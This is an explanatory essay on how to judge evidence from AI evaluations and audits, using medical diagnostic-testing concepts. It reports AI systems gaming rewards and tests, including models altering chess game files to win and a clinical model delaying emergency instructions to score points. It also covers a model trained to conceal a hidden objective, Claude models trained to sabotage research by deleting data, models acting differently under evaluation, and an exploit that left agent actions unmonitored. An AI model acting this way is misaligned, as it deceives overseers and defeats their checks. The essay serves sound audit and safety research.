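# Evidence standards for AI evaluations and audits

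## What evaluations and audits can tell us, and how they differ from safety measures

AI evaluations and audits are ways of finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the company behind it follows the safety practices it describes. AI companies run many of them in-house. Others are run by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR, which tests the most capable ("frontier") models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evaluations and audits, especially those by third parties, as an emerging pillar of AI risk management. The European Union's AI Act also requires the makers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026)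 points out that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

Much now depends on the results, and a reader of one of these reports has to decide how far to believe it. A useful starting point is what evaluations and audits each produce.

### Evaluations, monitors, red-teaming and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A common design gives several models the same list of prompts and grades their replies. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,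 notes in an explainer that many evaluation measures are proxies. For example, evaluators test whether a model would help with a biological attack by measuring things such as whether it gives relevant information or shortens the planning, because they can't carry out a real attack.

A monitor is a person or program that watches a system in operation and flags suspect behaviour. OpenAI uses one to watch its internal AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, and it can be used to test a monitor. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked inside OpenAI looking for ways around its monitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in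 pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including an exploit that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored.

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of a system or company against stated claims or standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a serious audit of a leading developer needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to provide something close to this by giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the company's own view of the dangers its models pose. This work counts as auditing because it checks a company's claims, even though Anthropic calls the people who do it evaluators.

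The field uses terms like "evaluation" loosely. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, use it broadly to cover any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. Readers can learn more about a report from what the testers did than from what it is called.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

Evaluations, red-teaming, audits and monitors are diagnostic steps, which directly produce information about a system. An intervention is an action meant to change what happens, such as retraining the model, adding a safeguard or delaying a release. A diagnostic step changes what people believe about the system, but the system continues to operate as before unless someone acts on the findings.

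Evaluators supply findings and companies make the changes, but everyday descriptions often don't separate evaluations from safety measures. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators to make their products safer, which is a fair account of the aim. The article also notes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues describe the process working as intended when the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems in models before release and the developers then addressed them.

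The OpenAI exercise gives outsiders fairly good evidence that the monitor had vulnerabilities in July, but weaker evidence that they have been fixed. OpenAI told the outside researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Medicine has worked with this distinction for much longer. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* divides the path from test to health into the test's accuracy, its effect on what doctors do, and the effectiveness of the treatment they then give. Any of these can fail while the others hold. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* cites an analysis of a large sample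 of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, which found that a test's effects on later procedures and treatments did not correlate with its effects on patients, and that accuracy was also a poor guide to usefulness.

For AI, then, readers have to judge separately whether a finding is accurate and whether acting on it helps. Suppose an evaluator proves that a model can help write malware, but the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and thousands of people hold copies. The finding is accurate, but nobody can recall the model. A crude test with many false alarms, on the other hand, can do good if the remedy takes few resources and does not harm systems that never needed it.

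### What a positive or a negative result means

Accuracy itself needs some unpacking, because a single figure for it conceals a lot. Take a test that flags 90% of faulty systems and also, by mistake, 5% of sound ones. The share of faulty systems that a test flags is its sensitivity, here 90%. The share of sound systems that it passes is its specificity, here 95%; the remaining 5% is the false-positive rate. Suppose also that 1% of all the systems under test have the fault. That is the base rate. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are then faulty and 9,900 are sound, and the results fall into a two-by-two table:

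| | Fault present | Fault absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the system | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Test passes the system | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged systems have the fault, so a flagged system has about a 15% chance of being faulty. Sound systems so outnumber faulty ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true detections. Of the 9,415 systems that pass, 10 have the fault, or about 0.1%. Most of the reassurance in that figure comes from the fault being rare, since the chance of a fault was only 1% before the test. Passing cut it roughly tenfold.

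The likelihood ratio isolates what the test itself contributed. It is the probability of a result if the fault is present, divided by the probability of the same result if the fault is absent. For a flag this is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. For a pass it is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. Updating a belief then takes one multiplication, provided one writes the chances as odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

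A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, or 18 chances in 117, which is the 15% in the table. Multiplying the original odds by 0.105 instead gives the 0.1%.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming the result looks. If an attack draws a harmful reply from 95% of models with a hidden flaw and 95% of models without it, a harmful reply is no evidence of the flaw. Kaur (2026) builds on this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that the value of a red-team result depends on how well the procedure discriminates between the hypotheses, which the attack success rate does not determine.

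The base rate matters just as much. With the same test, a flagged system has a 67% chance of having the fault if one system in ten has it, and a 95% chance if half do. *Who Wrote This? (2026)* gives a similar example of a detector for AI-written essays with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When 1% of the essays come from AI, a positive result is right about 16% of the time, and a higher base rate alone can raise that to 95%. Readers can't work out how likely a flag is to be right if an evaluation report gives error rates but no base rate. For many of the faults that worry people most, nobody knows the base rate, and about the best anyone can do is repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

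Stamatis and colleagues found a base rate of almost exactly 1% in real use. Clinicians read 600 randomly sampled conversations with Ash, without seeing the screening program's results, and found suicidal or self-harm content in 6. The program, itself a language model, had flagged all 6, plus 5 of the other 594. So 6 of its 11 flags (55%) were correct, far better than the 15% in the worked example, because its false-positive rate was under 1%. Its sensitivity was 100%, but that estimate is based on only six cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

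Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide to whether a test finds problems. The test in the table gets about 95% of its verdicts right, but a test that passed every system would get 99% right without finding any problems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) constructs a medical example with two AI "judges", models that grade another system's output, in this case clinical notes. Both judges agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes, but one misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five and raises five false alarms.

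Filling in the table requires knowing which systems really have the fault. The reference standard is the best available independent way of establishing this, and for much AI behaviour it is human judgement. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor raised flags and three urologists decided which of them mattered. Although the urologists used identical transcripts and guidelines, they agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance, and the AI auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion served as the reference.

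### When a test also changes what happens

El Filali and Bedar would resist a sharp distinction between diagnosis and action. They call evaluation "not merely diagnostic but decisional" because its results directly affect whether a company deploys a system, widens its use, rolls it back or grants it more autonomy. In their view, an organisation's statements about risk remain symbolic unless evaluation enforces them. This view has merit, because if a company's own rules bar the release of any model that scores above a threshold, whoever designs the test and sets the threshold is making policy.

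Yet their own diagram of the process places evaluation signals, such as pass or fail, at one stage and governance decisions, such as deploy or block, at the next. A rule connects the two, and it has to be justified separately. Suppose a regulator blocked every system that the test in the table flags. That would hold back 90 faulty systems and 495 sound ones, or five and a half sound systems for each faulty one. If blocking fully prevents the harm, the rule does more good than harm only when releasing a faulty system does more than five and a half times as much harm as holding back a sound one, which can't be determined from the test's sensitivity and specificity.

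A monitor that can block actions is a harder case, because the same program predicts harm and acts on the prediction. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of blocking. It compares AI agents under three arrangements: no predictor, a predictor of the harm an intended action might lead to that the agent could consult and ignore, and a predictor that could also block the action and send the agent back to revise it. On simulated digital office work, blocking raised the safety score of all four models, in one case from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, while advice alone lowered the score for two of them. On simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for one model and lowered it for the other three.

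The researchers then tampered with the forecasts. When they replaced the real explanation with irrelevant text, the safety score of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose by a further 3.5 points on the office tasks, while its task-completion score fell by 10.5. When they fully inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, presumably because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. They also replaced the forecasts with better evidence, obtained by running each action in an isolated copy of the environment. Safety was then 84.7, slightly below the score with ordinary forecasts. These scores come from simulation, and results may differ for other models. Even so, they show that a safety gain from a blocking monitor is weak evidence that the monitor predicts well, and that checking its predictions more carefully need not make the agent safer.

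An audit can change a developer's conduct before it begins. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the prospect of independent review may encourage developers to invest earlier in stronger safeguards. If it does, announcing the audit is itself an intervention, and perhaps a useful one, but auditors who see a company at its most careful learn less about how it usually behaves. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were examining it, so the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. Nothing in The Straits Times' account shows that the review prompted the expansion, and crediting the audit would require some idea of what OpenAI would have done anyway. Models pose a similar problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some frontier systems can recognise an evaluation and behave differently because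 of it.

The distinction is hardest to maintain when a score becomes a training target. El Filali and Bedar invoke Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that writes up medical visits. Its note omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but the note passes because the judge's marking scheme has no item for follow-up instructions. If the team then keeps whichever prompt scores highest, or retrains the scribe on the judge's verdicts, the omission may persist or spread even as scores rise. In terms of the two-by-two table, training against a test removes the faults the test catches but leaves, or even multiplies, the ones it misses. A sensitivity figure measured before the training therefore no longer describes the trained system.

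Some evidence suggests this happens in practice. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of clinical consultations in which a model was trained with a reward that added up points from a marking scheme. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on physicians' criteria held back from training. In another study, a change of prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and 13.1 according to a judge from a different model family. Correct diagnoses also fell, by 2 to 58 points depending on the model. Much of this research is recent and published as preprints, and the consultation study did not measure harm to patients.

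Abou Mrad and colleagues conclude that a judge whose scores select a prompt or train a model "becomes part of the intervention". They propose that any team using a judge should report what its scores mean, including what the judge misses. If the scores change a workflow or a model, the team should also test the changed system against the one it would replace, on cases not used in development and with assessors independent of the judge. They say the feasibility and benefits of these requirements still need testing, and they have clinical software in mind, but the reasoning applies to other systems too. When one activity both measures and intervenes, each role needs its own evidence. A blocking monitor needs a count of its hits and misses, and a separate comparison of what agents do with and without it. An announced audit needs grounds for thinking that the auditors saw ordinary conduct, and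 separately some sign that conduct improved and stayed improved after they left.

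## Choosing a study design that fits the claim

A study can count a monitor's hits and misses, or it can compare agents that work with and without the monitor. Many readers will trust the comparison more because it looks like a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance and compare how the groups fare. Medicine's rankings of evidence put these trials, and systematic reviews that pool them, at the top. *Guidelines for guideline developers*, a review of systems for grading evidence on medical tests, gives that order for studies of interventions. It adds that panels writing recommendations about tests often have no direct evidence of how testing affects patients, so they rely mostly on studies of accuracy.

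The ranking suits studies of whether a drug works. People who take a drug usually differ from people who don't, for example in age or severity of illness. Assigning the drug at random evens out those differences, so the drug probably caused any remaining gap in outcomes between the groups. A claim about accuracy doesn't involve comparing treated and untreated groups. To learn whether an audit detects a hidden flaw, researchers run it on a set of systems and check each verdict against the reference standard. They need both sound and faulty systems in the set, but they don't need a comparison group of unaudited systems.

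Randomly choosing which AI products to audit is a good way to test whether auditing reduces harm, but a poor way to test whether the audit's verdicts are right. Suppose a regulator chose 100 of 200 products by lot, sent auditors to those 100, and counted harmful incidents in both groups over the following year. If the counts were equal, the auditors may have missed the faults, the developers may have ignored the reports, or the repairs may have failed. If the audited products did better, the audit could still be inaccurate, since developers who expect a visit may take more care. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* explains that trials of medical tests compare whole strategies, each made up of a test and the treatment that follows it. The paper also observes that people commonly call such trials the gold standard for tests by analogy with treatments. That analogy holds for claims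 about benefit but not for claims about accuracy.

### Six levels of evidence for a test

Fryback and Thornbury gave medicine an alternative to a single ranking. Their paper, *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), sorts research on scans by what it measures, from the quality of the picture up to the costs and benefits for society. Researchers have since applied the six levels to other medical tests, and they extend to AI without much strain:

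| Level | Medical imaging | AI evaluation or audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The scanner produces a clear image | Repeated runs on the same model give similar scores |
| 2. Accuracy | Readings match the patient's true condition | Verdicts match the reference standard |
| 3. Effect on thinking | The doctor revises the diagnosis | The safety team revises its view of the model |
| 4. Effect on management | The patient gets different treatment | The developer retrains, restricts or delays the model |
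| 5. Outcomes | Patients live longer or better | Fewer people come to harm |
| 6. Value to society | The benefits justify the costs | The benefits justify the costs, including delays to useful systems |

In this scheme, success at each lower level is necessary but never sufficient for success higher up. The "necessary" part holds for benefits that come through the information a test provides, which are the benefits people usually claim for an AI audit, but a test can also help in other ways. One trial found that scans for low back pain made doctors more confident without changing their treatment plans. Even so, *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* reports slightly better outcomes among back-pain patients who had scans, which researchers attributed to reassurance.

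Most medical evidence is at the lower levels of the table. Radiology research rarely measures more than accuracy, according to *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that the trials companies run for American regulators mostly cover levels 1 and 2, which may not persuade insurers to pay for a test. The clinicians' reading of 600 conversations to check Ash's screening program is at level 2. OpenAI's patches after the outside review of its monitor are at level 4, but neither is evidence that fewer people came to harm.

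### How easy cases inflate accuracy

The best way to measure accuracy is to apply the test, and then the same reference standard, to every case in a representative mix that includes borderline ones. The people running the test and the people establishing the true answers shouldn't know each other's results.

An easier design compares obvious cases with obviously healthy controls, but it makes almost any test look good. An auditor might try a deception test on 50 models that lie constantly and 50 that show no sign of lying. If the test flags 48 of the liars, its sensitivity is 96%. But deceptive models in real use may lie only when a particular subject comes up. If three in ten of them are as blatant as the auditor's examples, and the test catches half of the others, its sensitivity in real use is about 64%. The false-positive rate will probably be worse too, because some honest models look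 suspicious, for instance when they write fiction narrated by a liar.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, set out to measure how much such shortcuts matter, using 184 published studies of 218 tests. Their yardstick builds on the diagnostic odds ratio, which sums up accuracy in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = odds of a flag if the fault is present / odds of a flag if it is absent

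The test in the earlier two-by-two table flags 90% of faulty systems (odds of 9 to 1) and 5% of sound ones (odds of 1 to 19), so its diagnostic odds ratio is 9 × 19 = 171. Lijmer's team divided the ratios from studies with a given weakness by the ratios from studies of the same test without it. The result is a relative diagnostic odds ratio, and a value above 1 means that the weak studies made the test look better. The team concluded that weak designs can exaggerate accuracy, particularly when the patients are unrepresentative or when different patients get different reference standards.

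Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, did a similar analysis of 487 studies, only one of which had no design deficiency. Studies that didn't enrol patients consecutively, as they arrived, had diagnostic odds ratios about 1.5 times as high. If the 171 above was inflated by that much, the true figure is 114. Assuming the sensitivity really is 90%, the false-positive rate must then be about 7.3% instead of 5%, and at a base rate of 1%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 15% to 11%. The size of the bias varies from one situation to another, so readers can't correct every such result by dividing by 1.5.

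Reviewers of medical studies use QUADAS-2 to look for these weaknesses. *Metabolomics for predicting hyperglycemia in pregnancy*, for example, is a plan for a review of tests for high blood sugar. Two investigators judge each study's risk of bias under four headings: patient selection, the test itself, the reference standard, and flow and timing, which covers who received which test and when. A third settles disagreements. STARD, a companion checklist, lists what researchers should report about an accuracy study so that others can make these judgements.

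Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues revised the tool in *QUADAS-3* (2026). Reviewers now start by describing the ideal accuracy trial for their question. They rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole, and a heading for analysis replaces flow and timing. A reader of an AI audit report can borrow the first step by writing down which systems the ideal study would include, in what proportions, who would know what, and who would decide the true answers. Rating each estimate separately also makes sense for audits, because a report may measure sensitivity well, on many faulty systems, and false positives badly, on a few hand-picked sound ones.

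### When accuracy is enough

Trials of medical tests are slow and often impractical, so Lord, Irwig and Simes asked in 2006 when accuracy figures would be enough without one. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, which all three later co-wrote, works through the main cases. If a new test is as accurate as the old one and also cheaper or less invasive, little more is needed than evidence that both lead to the same treatment. If the new test correctly clears more healthy people, it spares them treatment, and the main concern is what happens to the sick people it wrongly clears.

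The benefit of a more sensitive test is harder to judge because the extra cases it finds may not resemble those found before. MRI finds breast cancer growths that conventional imaging misses, and women with these growths often have more extensive surgery. Whether the surgery helps depends on whether the extra growths are risky enough to treat, and whether treatment works as well on them as on the growths doctors could already find. When doctors don't know, the paper recommends a randomised trial of the treatment among patients with the extra growths.

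An AI developer is in the same position when a new audit finds subtler faults than the old one did. Even if retraining fixed the blatant faults, it may do little for the subtle ones. Unlike a doctor, the developer can copy the model exactly, retrain one copy, leave the other alone, and compare them on fresh tests.

Panels that write medical guidelines often rate their confidence in evidence, from high to very low, with a system named GRADE. Under GRADE, an accuracy study isn't rated lower merely because it wasn't randomised. *Scandinavian guidelines for initial management of minor and moderate head trauma*, for instance, initially rated evidence high if it came from cohort studies that included patients whose diagnosis was uncertain and used an appropriate reference standard. Panels then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision, conflicting results or indirectness (evidence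 about a different question from the panel's).

A diagnostic test's accuracy is indirect evidence about health, and it is much weaker evidence when nothing links accurate results to better outcomes for patients. *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines* describes how one panel assessed testing for hepatitis B and C after reviews had found little or no evidence on patient outcomes. The panel accepted accuracy as a reasonable substitute because the tests do little direct harm and effective treatments exist, provided that people who test positive can get care.

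Some AI faults meet the hepatitis panel's conditions. If a chatbot gives out the wrong emergency number, the fix is easy and known to work, so a test's accuracy in detecting the error is good reason to run it. No equally dependable fix exists for a model that hides its aims, so evidence that a test detects such a fault accurately isn't enough to establish that testing is worthwhile.

### Matching claims about AI to designs

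The table below applies the same reasoning to five claims common in AI reports. "Elicitation" in the first row means testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability.

| Claim | Design that suits it | What the answer depends on | What doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can do X" | Serious elicitation, with an independent check of any success | How hard the testers tried, if the model fails | A high score on questions about X |
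| "The model rarely does X" | A large random sample of ordinary use, with both the number of failures and the total | How well the sample matches real use, and how reliably graders recognise X | A collection of striking failures |
| "This audit would catch X" | A blind run of the audit on a realistic mix of systems with and without X | The reference standard, and how subtle the faults are | A list of faults the audit has found |
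| "Access to the model helps novices do X" | Random assignment of novices to work with or without the model | What the comparison group may use, and how closely the task resembles X | The model's own score on X |
| "This audit regime reduces harm" | A comparison of similar developers or products with and without the regime, randomised if possible | How alike the groups were at the start, and how investigators count harm | The number of audits completed |

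The first claim requires the simplest study design. If testers confirm that a model has broken into a practice network once, they have shown that it can, and a control group would add nothing. Testing the third claim requires systems with known faults, which some researchers create by training a flaw into a model.

Case reports can be useful too, provided readers know how well each case is documented. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the medical case report to odd behaviour in AI models and grades the evidence on four levels. Level 1 covers a model's own account and uncontrolled observation. Level 2 is structured observation with partial controls. Level 3 is a controlled experiment that changes one thing at a time and has been repeated by the same group. Level 4 adds replication by a different group. Of the 20 cases, 8 are at Level 1, 11 at Level 2, one at Level 3 and none at Level 4. All eight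 Level 1 cases concern the same agent. In one, the agent recorded that it had asked no clarifying questions across 76 ambiguous instructions. In the Level 3 case, instructions to compete cut a model's rate of cooperation in a game from 95% to 20%.

Jeong's levels suit claims about what causes a behaviour. They are less helpful for the claims in the table, because even a Level 4 case wouldn't show how common a behaviour is. A claim that a model can do something may need only Level 2 evidence. One of Jeong's Level 2 cases comes from published reports that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, told to win at chess, altered the game's files instead of playing better moves. If the reports are accurate, the models can do this, whether or not anyone replicates it.

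### A randomised trial of AI help for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology that could also serve harmful ends, help that researchers often call "uplift". In the summer of 2025 the team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and the team registered its main outcome in advance.

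Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. This doesn't show that the models were no help, because the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

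Other results point towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059). The gap was wider and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison excludes 25 participants, which weakens the protection against bias that randomisation gives. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The team afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks, and it estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

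*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold guards against false alarms, but when the concern is that a model is dangerous, it also makes it easier to report that a trial found no significant uplift. The guidelines also emphasise effect sizes with confidence intervals, which readers of a safety trial would do well to look at first.

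This study randomly assigned access to the models, so it measured a property of those models when beginners use them, not the effect of a safety measure. The models had no safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, so the results don't show whether classifiers work. To test that, researchers would give everyone the model and randomly assign the classifier. The trial's direct effect was a change in beliefs, which is level 3 in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. Any reduction in harm depends on what people do in response.

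A trial's task also limits which claims the trial can support. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions, coding and other computer-based work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates studies of this kind, lists the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because a model that can answer the questions can raise its user's score on a written test with little help from the user, whereas laboratory work requires the user to recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

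The choice of comparison affects which claims a study can support. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a pre-launch version of the company's Beam model gave a novice more help than another model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Finding no difference could support the claim that releasing Beam adds little to the existing danger, but both models might still help a great deal. Reflection acknowledges that the study isn't statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence even for the narrower claim.

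The result from Hong and colleagues also depends on the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41%, and wrong advice from the models could explain part of the poor result. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. This rereading of one group's records is a better guide than the trial itself to whether the trial's result still applies, even though no ranking of evidence would place it above a randomised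 trial.

### When medicine's conditions are missing

AI evaluation lacks many of the conditions that medicine's methods depend on. There is often no agreed reference standard, only a few leading models exist at any time, and new ones replace them within months.

Medicine doesn't always have a perfect reference standard either. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, suggest comparing a new test with an old one using a "fair umpire", a third test that is imperfect but can tell sick from healthy and doesn't favour either test. If two AI judges disagree about whether some code is dangerous, evaluators could run the disputed code in an isolated environment and see what it does. That would show which judge is better, but not how much dangerous code both miss. Another language model would make a worse umpire if it shared training data, and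 perhaps blind spots, with one of the judges.

The shortage of models matters less for the many studies that sample people or conversations. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, and the clinicians checking Ash's screening program had 600 conversations. Samples like these can support fairly firm conclusions about one model but much weaker ones about any other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as informative about one specific configuration. The shortage is a serious problem for claims about audit regimes, because a regulator who randomly split half a dozen developers into two groups could not expect the groups to be alike.

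Speed is the hardest problem. One of the laboratory trial's authors writes in an essay for METR (2026) that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during the study. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 part-way through. Researchers can instead fix the model version, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises. This gives a cleaner estimate, but the model may be out of date by the time they publish. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the essay gives for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology test questions.

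The essay proposes running trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to each new model. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a bad trial result, which it can't do for copies of a model whose weights it has already published.

Medicine's numerical corrections can't be applied to AI, because nobody has the hundreds of comparable studies of AI tests needed to calculate a figure like Rutjes and colleagues' 1.5. The tools that rely on judgement are easier to apply, including the six levels, the QUADAS headings and GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating. In GRADE's terms, a trial of 2025 models is indirect evidence about 2026 models, so a reader can lower its rating without discarding it. Some of the trial's results will also stay useful for longer than others. The success rate of 5 in 76 among people who had only the internet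 depends little on any model, so researchers planning the next trial can use it to work out how many participants they need.

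## Measuring how often an audit catches a known fault

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, the auditors usually can't tell whether the model is sound or they missed a fault. Audits for hidden aims lack a reference standard because nobody can look up what a model's hidden aims are.

To measure how often an audit catches a known fault, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and compare the auditors' answers with the actual fault. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

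### How a blind auditing exercise works

A full exercise has five steps:

1. The organisers train a fault into one or more models and confirm that those models really show it.
2. They mix in sound models, so that the auditors have a chance to raise false alarms.
3. They hide the labels and fix the scoring rules.
4. The auditors investigate, ideally with the tools, access and time they would have in a real audit, and say how likely each model is to be faulty.
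5. The organisers compare the verdicts with the key. The faulty models give the audit's sensitivity, and the sound ones give its false-positive rate.

Control models are most useful when they match the faulty models in everything except the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five faulty models, each paired with a control. Both models in a pair learned from the same user prompts, but the control's training answers were always well behaved. An auditor who noticed only signs of extra training couldn't tell the two apart. Setting the judging rules early also matters, because a vague report is easy to count as a hit once the answer is known. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) fixed their answer key and judging rules before the first audit.

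Many exercises include no models without faults, so they measure how often auditors can name a fault when they know there is one. A real audit is harder because there may be nothing to find.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise with one model and four teams. The organisers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, make 52 specific errors, all of them invented. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The finished model did whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, and it didn't disclose this when asked.

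The teams knew that something was wrong but not what. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told them about one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. Three teams answered correctly after finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The best team found it with one researcher working for 90 minutes. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

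Three of the four teams found the fault, but this doesn't establish a sensitivity of 75%. All four examined the same model, so the result shows how teams vary on one fault, not what share of faults a team would catch. The exercise included no model without a fault, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The fourth team's failure is consistent with the idea that access to training data matters, but one team can fail for many reasons, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. Anthropic also doubts that a real model's training data would contain such a clear explanation of the fault.

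The best team used a tool that picks out concepts active inside a model, and the tool seemed to have extracted a secret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same phrase, found the incriminating documents just as well. The tool did better than the search at explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. An auditing method's success is stronger evidence that the method is useful when a simple method has failed on the same problem.

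### Three saboteurs and two sound models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would notice a Claude model that worked against the company. Such a model could undermine Anthropic's safety work, because the company uses Claude to write research code and help assess new models. The team trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two versions without the sabotage training as sound models. They called the saboteurs "overt" because they hadn't trained them to evade an audit.

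Petri, an automated auditing agent, ran test conversations with the models using the same settings as a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. It scored the transcripts for several kinds of bad behaviour and summarised its findings. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without knowing the labels, and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other models.

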